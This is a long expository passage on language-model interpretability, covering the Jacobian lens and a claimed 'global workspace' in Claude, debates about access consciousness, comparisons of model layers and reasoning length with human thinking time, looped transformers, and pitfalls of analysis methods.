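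Here, being conscious of a face means being able to report it, reason about it and use it to decide what to do. Philosophers call this functional sense access consciousness, and distinguish it from phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to see the face.

The theory predicts several signatures that experimenters can look for. The most basic is broadcast, which makes the contents of the workspace available to every processor. Some of those processors produce speech, so people can usually report what they are conscious of, and these reports are the standard test for access. Another signature is limited capacity. Dehaene and Naccache hold that the workspace can attend to only one representation at a time, which would explain why people absorbed in a task can fail to notice someone dressed as a gorilla.

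Entry to the workspace is also sudden. About 250 milliseconds after a stimulus strong enough to be noticed, brain activity jumps, spreads widely and sustains itself. Dehaene and Naccache call this ignition. A weaker stimulus produces only a local wave that dies away. At the threshold, the same stimulus sometimes ignites the network and sometimes doesn't, so responses fall into two groups with few in between. This account comes from the theory's proponents, and rival theories explain access differently.

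### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from report. They looked for activity that makes a model more likely to say a certain word at some point, even if it isn't about to say it now. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, relies on one matrix for each layer ℓ:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

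Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h(final, t′) is the residual stream at the end of the model, at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final vector changes when one slightly changes each number in the earlier vector. The researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 passages of text. To read a layer, they multiply its activity by J(ℓ) and then convert the result into word probabilities as the model does with its final vector:

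lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

The function norm rescales the vector, W turns it into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to say.

In any single passage, a change to the residual stream may affect the output for reasons specific to that passage. Averaging over many passages keeps the effects that recur. The logit lens is the special case in which J(ℓ) leaves its input unchanged. The Jacobian lens produces readable words at earlier layers than the logit lens, but both produce mostly noise in the first third of the model.

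The lens gives every token a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. A model has more tokens than dimensions, so combining these vectors freely could reproduce any activity. The J-space therefore includes only sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of the model's activity never accounts for more than 10% of the variation.

To intervene, the researchers usually swap two words. Suppose that the activity contains the "spider" vector with strength 5 and the "ant" vector with strength 1. They exchange the two strengths and leave the rest of the activity alone:

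h′ = h − 4v(spider) + 4v(ant)

### Swapping the intermediate

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the model's middle layers, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to "6".

They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer changed to fit the new intermediate in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of three models from 2025, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

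These swaps address some limits of the Dallas experiment. They cover more prompts, and the basic swap exchanges strengths that the model produced, whereas in the Dallas experiment the researchers pushed the Texas features below zero. Success therefore suggests that the answer usually depends more on the intermediate than on any shortcut. The estimate isn't exact, because the researchers apply the swap at every token position and across many layers.

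The failures are harder to interpret. The model may have used a shortcut, or the J-lens vector may have poorly matched the model's own representation of the intermediate. Many concepts have no single-token name. To change the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, the researchers had to build vectors for the whole names "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven", because the vectors for "tch" and "beeth" didn't work.

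A swap could also succeed because the "ant" vector happened to contain a little of "6", so that adding it promoted the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers at different depths. Swapping the intermediates took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the intermediate before it has worked out the answer.

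They then asked whether other representations of the same concept would work as well. They estimated each concept's full representation by averaging the model's activity over suitable prompts, and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The table shows how often swapping each part had the intended effect, both when Claude had to name an item it had been told to think of, such as a sport, and in two-hop recall.

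| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five words | New answer to a two-hop question |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Everything else | 5% | 28% |
| Everything else, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In two-hop recall, the J-space part explained about 10–15% of the variation in the representation but produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the rest has its effect mainly when later layers convert it back into J-space activity.

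The results in the first column are partly due to the method, since the researchers chose J-lens vectors for their effect on the model's output. Adding the "ant" vector should therefore make the model more likely to output "ant". The second column is more informative because the method doesn't guarantee that adding the same vector will make the model output "6".

Broadcast also requires that many different computations can use the same representation. To test this, the researchers applied the same swap, replacing France with China, to prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. Claude gave the right answer for China each time. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers at normal strength. Swaps failed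 mostly where the original word had been weak in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that the lens misses.

### A couplet, a choice and a sum

The same method gives a new example of planning. After "The soldier marched into the night," Claude continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light".

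Both words rhyme with "night", so the swap changed the planned word, not just the planned sound. Maar and colleagues had only limited success making this kind of change in open models. The word before the rhyme also changed, as backward planning requires. But this is one couplet, and the model could also have chosen "morning" simply because the swap made it write about light. A pair of rhymes with several equally natural lead-ins would be a better test.

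In another example, the researchers showed Claude a series of past choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it whether to repeat the choice or switch. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one, although the prompt mentioned both strategies. Swapping these representations reversed the choice in both cases. The model had therefore selected a strategy before it produced a letter, though the experiment doesn't show that it compared the likely results of the two strategies.

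In arithmetic, several intermediate steps can appear in order. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then the answer, 49. Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage depth, from 0 to 100. All three values began to rise in the lens's ranking at about the same layer, but 21 reached the top first, at around layer 71. 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Replacing activity at different depths confirmed that the model uses the values in this order. The order is clearer here than in the longer chains of facts studied by Liu and colleagues, where the answer could become readable before the intermediate steps. In a sum like this one, no loose association leads from the first numbers to the answer.

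### What works without the J-space

According to the theory, people can do well-practised tasks without the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the same division in Claude by giving it a passage in Spanish and swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude said French when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

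Across eight passages, the lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all these tasks, but the name affected the answer only when Claude had to report the language or reason from it. So finding a word in the model's activity, even with the Jacobian lens, doesn't show that the model is using that word for the task.

Some information appears in the J-space only when the model is asked about it. When Claude continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where Claude broke a line.

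The researchers also removed J-space activity in bulk, taking out the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to say next. At the strongest setting, two-hop accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but Claude could still write fluently, classify sentiment, judge whether a sentence was grammatical and find an answer in a passage. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic describes the result as a loss of Claude's "higher-order cognitive functions".

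That description is too broad, because scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, hardly changed. Translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets got much worse. The tasks that held up also mostly have the model choose among given options or labels, while those that got worse mostly require it to produce an answer. A damaged signal may be enough to choose among four options but not to produce a word unprompted. Giving the two-hop questions as multiple choice would help separate the two explanations. The language swaps avoid this problem, since Claude wrote freely both when the swap affected it and when it didn't.

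Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that a task could be defined as "automatic" for a language model if it doesn't need the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would then be true by definition, so it would no longer count as a successful prediction.

Removing Claude's J-space did less damage when Claude could write out its reasoning. With the J-space removed, Claude did much better on mathematical word problems when it could reason in writing than when it had to answer directly, as we would expect if the J-space normally holds intermediate results.

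### Capacity and ignition

The J-space seems to work like a workspace only between about layers 38 and 92. In earlier layers, the lens shows little of interest, and in later layers it mostly shows the next word. Within this range, the MLP layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and certain attention heads copy them from one position to another. Removing the 1% of heads best suited to this copying reduced how often Claude could report a word planted in its activity from 54% to 9%. Removing them changed Claude's top next-word prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when the researchers removed random heads.

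A typical position has about 25 J-lens vectors active above chance, but many of them stand for aspects of one idea. The researchers tested capacity by having Claude read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the lens showed only about six of those read so far across all the layers in the range, and one or two in any single layer. When the words were all of one kind, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few words, including animals that Claude hadn't reached yet. When the list switched from animals to colours, most of the animals disappeared within a few words. So the J-space seems to represent the topic of a list more than its individual items.

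Claude can also hold something in the J-space while doing an unrelated task. When told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence correctly, and the lens showed "nine" in one group of layers and "seven" in a later one. Telling Claude not to think about a subject often brought that subject into the J-space, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

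Two such tasks interfere with each other only in some cases. When Claude had to keep both citrus fruits and farm animals in mind, the two subjects appeared at the same positions about as often as expected by chance. When one task was a sum, the answer and the other subject appeared together at only 9% of positions, against 29% expected by chance. The share of trials in which the answer appeared prominently anywhere fell from 95% to 72%. This limit is milder than the single-representation bottleneck that Dehaene and Naccache describe in people.

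To look for ignition, the researchers gave Claude ambiguous words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they filled the gap with a blend of the initial vectors of two country names:

blend = (1 − α) · country B + α · country A

In early layers, the activity shifted gradually from B to A as α increased. From around layer 38 onward, the activity stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. Even at the most ambiguous blend, the activity for most sentences ended up clearly closer to one country.

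The switch resembles the two groups of responses that neuroscientists see at the threshold of awareness. But activity outside the J-space also began to switch abruptly, only slightly later and less sharply, so the effect isn't specific to the supposed workspace. A network that has learned to tell countries apart might settle on one without having a workspace. In the brain, ignition also includes feedback that amplifies activity in the areas that first processed the stimulus, but a transformer's later layers can't amplify activity in its earlier ones.

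### The assessment of the theory's authors

Dehaene and Naccache call the work "a landmark in consciousness research". They accept that the J-space, like the brain's workspace, supports report, is selective, has wide connections and serves deliberate reasoning more than routine processing. The resemblance impresses them more because the J-space emerged in training without anyone designing it. This suggests to them that a workspace may be a general solution for any system that has to reuse intermediate results. They describe the swaps as an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscientists".

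They also list differences. Feedback between brain areas sustains the human workspace even when a person is resting, while a transformer is active only when it has text to process. They say a model's successive layers and tokens might partly make up for this. In their theory, the brain's workspace has dedicated cells, but the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. They consider this difference important for neuroscience but largely irrelevant to whether a machine could be conscious.

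Claude also has no lasting episodic memory, and no body to give it a location or signals of pleasure and pain. Dehaene and Naccache think it therefore probably lacks a sense of being the same self over time.

They proposed that Anthropic give Claude the tests that researchers use on human participants and patients. In one, people hear sequences such as AAAAB many times. The final B breaks the run of As but fits the pattern across sequences, which people learn only if they are conscious. Another test would show a model images of increasing contrast to see whether the J-space responds suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually. They also want to know whether the J-space represents the model's confidence and errors.

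Gurnee and colleagues have since given Claude a version of a test in which people have to avoid an obvious response. A sentence implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and Claude had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the early part of the workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to say "France". But across 63 such items, removing the vector for the implied answer made Claude fail about five times as often when it had to avoid that answer. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the prefrontal cortex's role in holding back a habitual response.

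Another proposal concerns trace conditioning, in which people learn that one event predicts another after a gap of a second or two. According to the theory, they have to keep the first event consciously in mind to bridge the gap. In a version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last (if "violin" comes first, "river" comes last), with other words in between. Preliminary results suggest that removing J-space activity harms performance only when there is a gap. The analogy is loose, because people have to keep the first event active, whereas a model can use attention to look back at "violin" at any later point in the sequence. If the J-space matters for this task, it may be because it helps the model find or use the earlier word.

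### Set, stream or workspace?

Anthropic published Dehaene and Naccache's piece alongside two others in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one of these, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, separate three claims that "global workspace" runs together:

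1. Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
2. These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has.
3. The stream is a workspace in the theory's sense, connecting specialised modules and broadcasting to all of them.

They find the evidence strong for the first claim and suggestive for the second. The capacity limits and specialised attention heads are what one would expect from a stream. But the lens selects representations for their influence on later words, so it might pick out many that are influential for unrelated reasons. No one has yet explained what determines whether a representation enters the J-space, and the answer could show whether they all enter through the same mechanism. On the third claim, Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of separate modules.

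Tait, in *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, rejects the third claim because information in a transformer moves only forward through the layers, so no workspace can send anything back to the layers that produced it. Biran and colleagues found failures in two-hop recall that support this objection, in which a model identified John Lennon too late to retrieve his spouse. In global workspace theory, broadcast reaches every processor, but in a transformer it reaches only the later layers, unless the model writes the result in its output.

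The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects to the definition. *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* summarises his argument that the researchers dropped most of the theory's requirements and kept those that naturally accompany reportability, which makes the claim trivial and unfalsifiable. The criticism has force against the word "workspace" but less against the experiments, several of which could have failed. For example, the "ant" vector might have produced "ant" and never "6", and the Spanish-to-French swap might have made Claude write French.

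Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, is convinced that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate results but takes no strong position on the comparison with the brain. He and two colleagues also tried to repeat the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swaps had a weak effect on the model's reports, and instructions to keep something in mind had a moderate effect. The experiments on intermediates in other languages worked well, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the replication had mistakes or the model is less capable.

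Their result on two-hop recall is the most important for the comparison with people. Swapping the intermediate changed the answer, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. The model may represent "Paris" as roughly "France" plus "capital city", in which case a clue such as champagne could supply a general association with France that leads to Paris without a separate first step. This is the added-cues route from the Dallas question. In Claude, the gap in depth between the two kinds of swap is evidence against this route, but in Qwen nothing yet rules it out. A claim about language models in general therefore needs tests with harder questions and more models. These tests are feasible because the lens performs nearly as well with ten passages as with 1,000, and *JLence*, an independent reimplementation, runs on a laptop with models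 of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

### Access and experience

Ned Block introduced the distinction between access and phenomenal consciousness in 1995 because he worried that researchers were measuring one and drawing conclusions about the other. Someone might briefly experience something and forget it before they could report it, and an experiment that relied on reports would miss that experience. Gurnee and colleagues confine their claims to access consciousness and take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

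Dehaene and Naccache think that explaining access leaves nothing about consciousness unexplained. They expect the "hard problem" of why there is experience at all to dissolve as scientists learn how the brain processes conscious information, and they suspect that anyone who still thinks something is missing is tacitly assuming dualism. On this view, evidence that a machine has a workspace is direct evidence that it is conscious to some degree.

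Others think that access could exist without experience. Butlin and colleagues point out that theories like this one were developed by comparing conscious and unconscious states in people. Such comparisons can't show whether experience depends on something present in both states, such as living cells or a body to regulate. Some philosophers and scientists hold that experience requires a biological substrate. If so, a model could have a perfect workspace and feel nothing. Recurrent processing theory ties experience to feedback within sensory areas, and a transformer has no such feedback within a single pass. Gurnee and colleagues reply that the number of processing steps may be what matters, rather than the feedback itself.

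Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain whether language models have experiences, but they think the findings should modestly raise the estimated chance that they do. They add that access might matter morally in its own right, for instance because it lets a system deliberate about its goals. Nanda says the work hardly changed his view of whether models are conscious. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, accepts the resemblance to access consciousness but considers it premature to call any part of the model's processing conscious.

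In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness, and found words such as "thinking" and "feeling" throughout the J-space. When they removed the strongest J-space activity, Claude still wrote fluently about its own processing, but in a detached, mechanical way. The same thing happened when they asked it to describe what someone else feels on opening a letter from a person they haven't heard from in years. Since the removal affected Claude's descriptions of an imagined person's experience as well as its own, the change in how it describes itself is not evidence that it had any experience before the removal.

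## Do a model's layers correspond to moments of human thought?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token, however hard the question is, whereas activity in a brain can pass through the same circuits repeatedly for as long as the person keeps thinking. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that the number of processing steps might matter more than feedback itself. If so, a model's successive layers could serve the same function as successive moments of human thought, and a model with enough layers would not need feedback.

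### Running out of layers

If a 12-layer model stored each fact in just one layer, it could identify Texas in layer 8 and then find Austin if the state's capital were stored in layer 10. It could not find Austin if the capital were stored in layer 5, because that layer would already have run. Biran and colleagues found failures of this kind in real models.

Longer chains make the problem worse. If every fact is equally likely to be in any layer, the chance that k facts are in a usable order is the number of ways to choose k different layers, divided by the number of ways to place k facts:

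P(k) = C(12, k) / 12ᵏ

This gives probabilities of 46% for two facts, 13% for three and 2% for four. Real models can do better by storing a fact in several layers, though moving information between tokens also uses up layers.

The model can get round the problem by writing a word. Once it has written "Texas", the word enters the next pass at layer 1, and layer 5 can supply Austin. Attention alone can't do this, because a layer attending to an earlier token reads that token's residual stream as it was on reaching the same layer. Anything the model works out in layer 8 is therefore available only from layer 9 onwards. The model can return information to layer 1 only by writing it, one token at a time.

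### Retrieval times in people

If people retrieve facts one after another, each extra fact should take extra time. Allan Collins and Ross Quillian tested this in *Retrieval Time from Semantic Memory* (1969). They proposed that memory is a hierarchy, with "canary" below "bird" and "bird" below "animal", and that people store each property at the highest level where it generally holds. "Can sing" belongs with "canary", "can fly" with "bird" and "has skin" with "animal". Volunteers took about 1.3 seconds to confirm that a canary can sing and nearly 1.5 seconds to confirm that it has skin. Collins and Quillian estimated that moving up one level takes about 75 milliseconds and retrieving a property about 225.

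These figures would be the human counterpart of layers per hop, but later experiments undermined them. Carol Conrad pointed out in 1972 that people associate canaries with singing more strongly than with skin. When she controlled for strength of association, the number of levels made little difference. In 1973, Lance Rips, Edward Shoben and Edward Smith found that people confirm that a dog is an animal faster than that it is a mammal, although the hierarchy places "mammal" closer to "dog". In 1975, Collins and Elizabeth Loftus replaced the strict hierarchy with a network in which activation spreads along many links at once.

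Ratcliff and McKoon questioned the idea that activation takes longer to travel farther. In 1981, they had people study short texts and then measured how one word primed another. Priming began equally early whether the words were close together or far apart in the text's structure, and distance affected only how strong the priming became.

A slower answer is therefore poor evidence of an extra step. Conrad's objection is the shortcut problem again, since people may link "canary" directly to "can fly". A better measurement would use questions that no direct association can answer, such as Greenblatt's question about the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death. It would compare how long people take to answer the whole question with how long they take to answer each half.

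### Layers and milliseconds

Electrodes on the surface of the brain allow a closer comparison with layers. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, recorded brain activity in nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. They gave the same text to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and took the vector for each word from every layer. For each electrode and layer, they fitted linear models that used these vectors to predict brain activity at times from two seconds before each word began to two seconds after. They noted the time at which each layer's vectors best predicted the activity.

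| Region | Electrodes | Correlation between layer number and best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near the auditory cortex | 28 | No clear order |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 46 | 0.85 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 |

In the temporal pole, GPT-2 XL's first layer best predicted brain activity about 100 milliseconds before a word began, and its last layer best predicted activity about 400 milliseconds after it began. These figures are for words the model had predicted correctly. Llama 2 gave similar results.

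Later layers might match later brain activity simply because early layers mostly reflect the previous word and late layers the current one. To test this, Goldstein and colleagues made 10,000 sets of artificial layers by blending the first layer with the last. The real layers matched the timing of brain activity significantly better than the artificial ones did.

The correlations are still weaker evidence than they look. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so 48 layers provide far fewer than 48 independent observations. A correlation with layer number also reflects only the order of events, and many different processes that start from a word's form and arrive at its meaning in context would produce a similar order. Goldstein and colleagues tested an alternative, a set of hand-built features for sounds, word parts, syntax and meaning, and found no matching order. But with only four levels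 to arrange, they had little chance of finding one. The next section covers other confounds in predicting brain activity.

The recordings also suggest a limit to the resemblance, because the sequence unfolded over time within a single brain area, whereas a transformer spreads it over separate layers. Goldstein and colleagues infer that recurrent networks may fit the cortex better.

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, compared layers with behaviour instead. They tested 18 language models, with between 124 million and 405 billion parameters, and two vision models. In one task, 56 people typed the capitals of places whose largest city is not the capital. Someone asked about Illinois, for example, may think of Chicago before Springfield. The researchers used the logit lens to compare the two cities at each layer:

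preference = log P(Springfield) − log P(Chicago)

On these questions, OLMo 2 13B, a mid-sized model, favoured the largest city in its middle layers and the capital by the end. GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout, while Llama 3.1 405B favoured the right one throughout.

Hu and colleagues turned such curves into measures, including the layer after which a model consistently ranks the right answer highest. They used these to predict people's accuracy, response times and how often they pressed the backspace key. Adding one of these measures often gave better predictions than the final layer alone. Some measures explained a substantial share of the variation in people's responses, but many combinations of model and measure explained almost none, and larger models did not consistently do better.

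The match shows that some of the same questions are hard for people and models. It is weaker evidence that they resolve the difficulty in the same way. People write and talk about Chicago far more often than Springfield, so Chicago would interfere with recalling Springfield in almost any memory that strengthens with use.

### Is a stack of layers an unrolled loop?

A recurrent network applies the same function f at every step, while an ordinary transformer has a different function for each layer:

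recurrent network: h(next step) = f(h)

transformer: h(next layer) = f_ℓ(h)

A transformer with 48 layers could in principle imitate 48 steps of a recurrent network, which is why some researchers describe its layers as an unrolled loop. But to imitate repeated searches of one memory, it would need a copy of the relevant facts in every layer where a search might happen.

Researchers can test whether this matters with looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing a token. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. During training, every fact appeared on its own, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a two-hop question. The test questions combined facts from that 5%.

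A four-layer model failed completely when it ran its layers once. The same design learned to answer when it ran them twice, and learned in under a third of that training time when it ran them four times. An ordinary eight-layer model, which has the same depth as four layers run twice, recovered the intermediate answer but never managed the second hop, because nothing in training had pushed it to store the facts for that hop in its later layers as well. The looped model succeeded because its second step could search the same memory as its first, as in REMERGE.

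Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, examined two of Kohli and colleagues' models on longer chains. The intermediate results became decodable in order. One model, trained with varying numbers of loops, first reached 80% accuracy on six-hop questions at the second loop and on twelve-hop questions at the fifth. Each loop has four layers, so the six extra hops took about 12 layers, or two per hop. The other model, which always ran six loops in training, needed four loops for six hops and six loops for twelve, or about 1.3 layers per extra hop. These figures are rough because the researchers checked the answers only at the end of each loop, but they show that one loop can hold several hops and so isn't a unit of thought.

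The researchers also replaced the representation of an intermediate in ten-hop questions with one from another chain. The later intermediates and the answer changed to match. When the replacement came from a question that had reached the same entity by a different route, the answer stayed the same in more than 99.5% of cases. The later steps therefore depended on which entity the intermediate was and not on how the model had reached it, which is almost exactly what the intervention test requires.

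Another of their experiments gives a reason not to treat layers as moments in time. They trained models on invented biographies and measured how much of each answer a decoder could read at each depth. Looped models reached half of their final score between 23% and 65% of the way through, depending on how many people they had memorised. Ordinary models of equal depth reached that point between 81% and 99% of the way through. But when the researchers trained looped models to give the answer after every loop, almost all the information was readable after the first loop. The depth at which a fact appears therefore depends partly on when the model is trained to produce it, and may be a poor measure of how much work it takes to find the fact.

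These were tiny models in artificial worlds, but Ouro, a family of looped models that run their whole stack of layers four times, was trained on ordinary text. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, the 2025 paper that introduced Ouro, reports that models with more loops learned three-hop questions faster and better. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026) examines what the later loops do. Its prompts listed who had which box and what colour each box contained, then asked for the colour in one person's box. Between the first loop and the third, accuracy rose from 58% to 94% in the smaller model and from 65% to nearly 100% in the larger. On questions that needed only one of the facts, accuracy was at least 95% after the first loop.

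Mu and Wang took the model's attention queries at the last token in loop 3 and put them into loop 1. This corrected 90% of the relevant errors in the smaller model and 97% in the larger, compared with 24% and 21% for queries from other questions. In the smaller model, the swap changed only the ranking of the four possible colours, since loop 1 didn't produce a colour by itself. They also swapped in queries from a prompt where Bob had a different box. The most common result, in 45% and 48% of cases, was the colour that the new box contained in the original prompt, so the later queries often specify which box to look in. In the larger model, though, about a third of the answers followed the position of a line in the list instead.

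The prompt in this experiment contained the facts, so the task was more like reasoning about a written text than recalling from memory. With natural questions, the repair was weaker in the larger model and absent in the smaller one.

Looping also doesn't give a model everything that recurrence gives a brain. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) found workspace-like representations in Ouro and in Huginn, a model that repeats a block of four layers. Ouro rebuilds these representations in every loop, so an intervention must continue through all the remaining loops to work. In Huginn, they persist through all 16 repetitions tested, but only because the model keeps receiving the original input and recomputing them. Neither model has the self-sustaining activity that global workspace theory describes.

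Vision research provides evidence that recurrence matters for human timing. In the 2020 paper *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, 20 people judged whether images showed something animate. Recurrent networks predicted their reaction times better than feedforward networks. One of the feedforward networks was an unrolled copy of a recurrent network, except that its weights could differ from step to step. That control is the closest match to an ordinary transformer, although recognising an image is very different from recalling two facts.

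### Written steps and thinking time

A model that writes a chain of thought can run more passes on a harder problem, so the length of its reasoning compares more naturally with human thinking time than its number of layers does. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared reasoning length with human time on seven kinds of problem. They measured length in tokens because the seconds a model takes depend more on its hardware than on how much reasoning it does, as MIT News explains in *The cost of thinking*.

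Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, summarise how token counts from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 correlated with human response times. Within a single kind of problem, the correlation averaged 0.57, so token counts accounted for about a third of the variation. Across the seven kinds of problem, the correlation was 0.97, but this was based on only seven averages, ranging from easy arithmetic to visual puzzles.

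Critics doubted that the tokens reflect work at all. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) made another model, gpt-oss-120b, write more, less or nothing before answering. Its accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks. They suggest that models have simply learned from their training data to write more about problems that look difficult.

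Their result shows that the model could solve many of these problems without the written steps, presumably within its layers. For those problems, the length of the written reasoning can track difficulty even if the model doesn't need it to reach the answer. But imitation probably doesn't fully explain the correlation. Hu and Wang describe earlier work on models trained to copy the reasoning of stronger ones. These models still wrote at length, but their correlation with human times averaged 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they copied. If imitating long examples were enough, the two correlations should have been about the same.

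Hu and Wang also tested finer differences in arithmetic, such as whether a sum involves carrying. The models produced more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. This conflicts with Vankov and colleagues, who found similar token counts for one-digit and two-digit sums, but they tested only 12 problems. Hu and Wang also found that the match with people stays the same at low, medium and high effort, but this is less informative because the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote.

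People and models differ in how long they work on attempts that fail. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data to compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the visual puzzles, people spent about 27% longer on successful attempts, whereas among models the failed attempts were longer. People apparently gave up early on some puzzles, while models kept writing, with more expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "hmm". The pattern was the same on a set of intuitive reasoning problems. On a third task, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately, but each model had made only five to eight errors.

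So models and people take longer on roughly the same problems, but they differ in when they stop. The comparison is limited because Wang had only one attempt by each model at each problem. Failed attempts may be longer partly because the models that fail more often also produce longer attempts in general, rather than because any one model runs longer when it is failing.

De Varda and colleagues defend their finding at what Marr would call the level of the problem, where any sensible system does more work on harder cases. They leave open which algorithm does that work. They also note that the written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, which suggests that much of the computation happens outside the written reasoning.

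None of their tasks was designed to measure recall of stored facts in sequence. To compare the effect of each hop directly, researchers could give people and models the same one-, two- and three-hop questions, after checking that each knows the separate facts. If both work through a chain, each hop should add time for people and loops or tokens for models. The same questions should take unusually little time or computation for both only where a shortcut exists.

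## Which similarities are produced by the method of analysis?

The match between a model's layers and the timing of brain activity depends on a fitted regression, and the Dallas circuit depends on a substitute network. Methods like these can produce patterns that don't exist in the model or the brain.

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified parts of its brain as responding to the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes this error to a missing correction for multiple comparisons. If a scan covers 50,000 points and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, about 50 will look active even when none are.

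The same paper describes a similar exercise with BERT, an early language model. The researchers gave it random weights and recorded its activity on 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe could still distinguish positive reviews from negative ones to some extent, because a random network passes on some information about the words it receives, and a word like "awful" is a good clue. A probe on a trained model therefore has to do better than a probe on an untrained one, not just better than chance.

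### What an attribution graph leaves out

Nobody can interpret the correction terms in an attribution graph or trace where they come from, and on some prompts they leave nearly all of the computation unexplained. When a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malicious code, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were correction terms, and the graph could not show why Claude refused.

The frozen attention patterns leave a larger gap. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why Claude attended to that word, which is the interesting part. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have since filled some of the gap. An attention score is the product of a query and a key.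 If each of these is roughly a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ wᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activity of feature i at the position that is attending, bⱼ is the activity of feature j at the position it might attend to, and wᵢⱼ is how strongly the attention head responds to that pair. In the Sally prompt, features for the name of an aunt or uncle contributed to the score. When the researchers suppressed them in the relevant heads, Claude gave other typical names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

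The Dallas graph shows what information passes from one step to the next, but it is built with the model's choice of which positions to attend to already fixed. Positions compete for attention, and the method doesn't yet show automatically why some receive less than others. This limits the comparison with people, because accounts of human recall such as REMERGE are largely about competition between memories.

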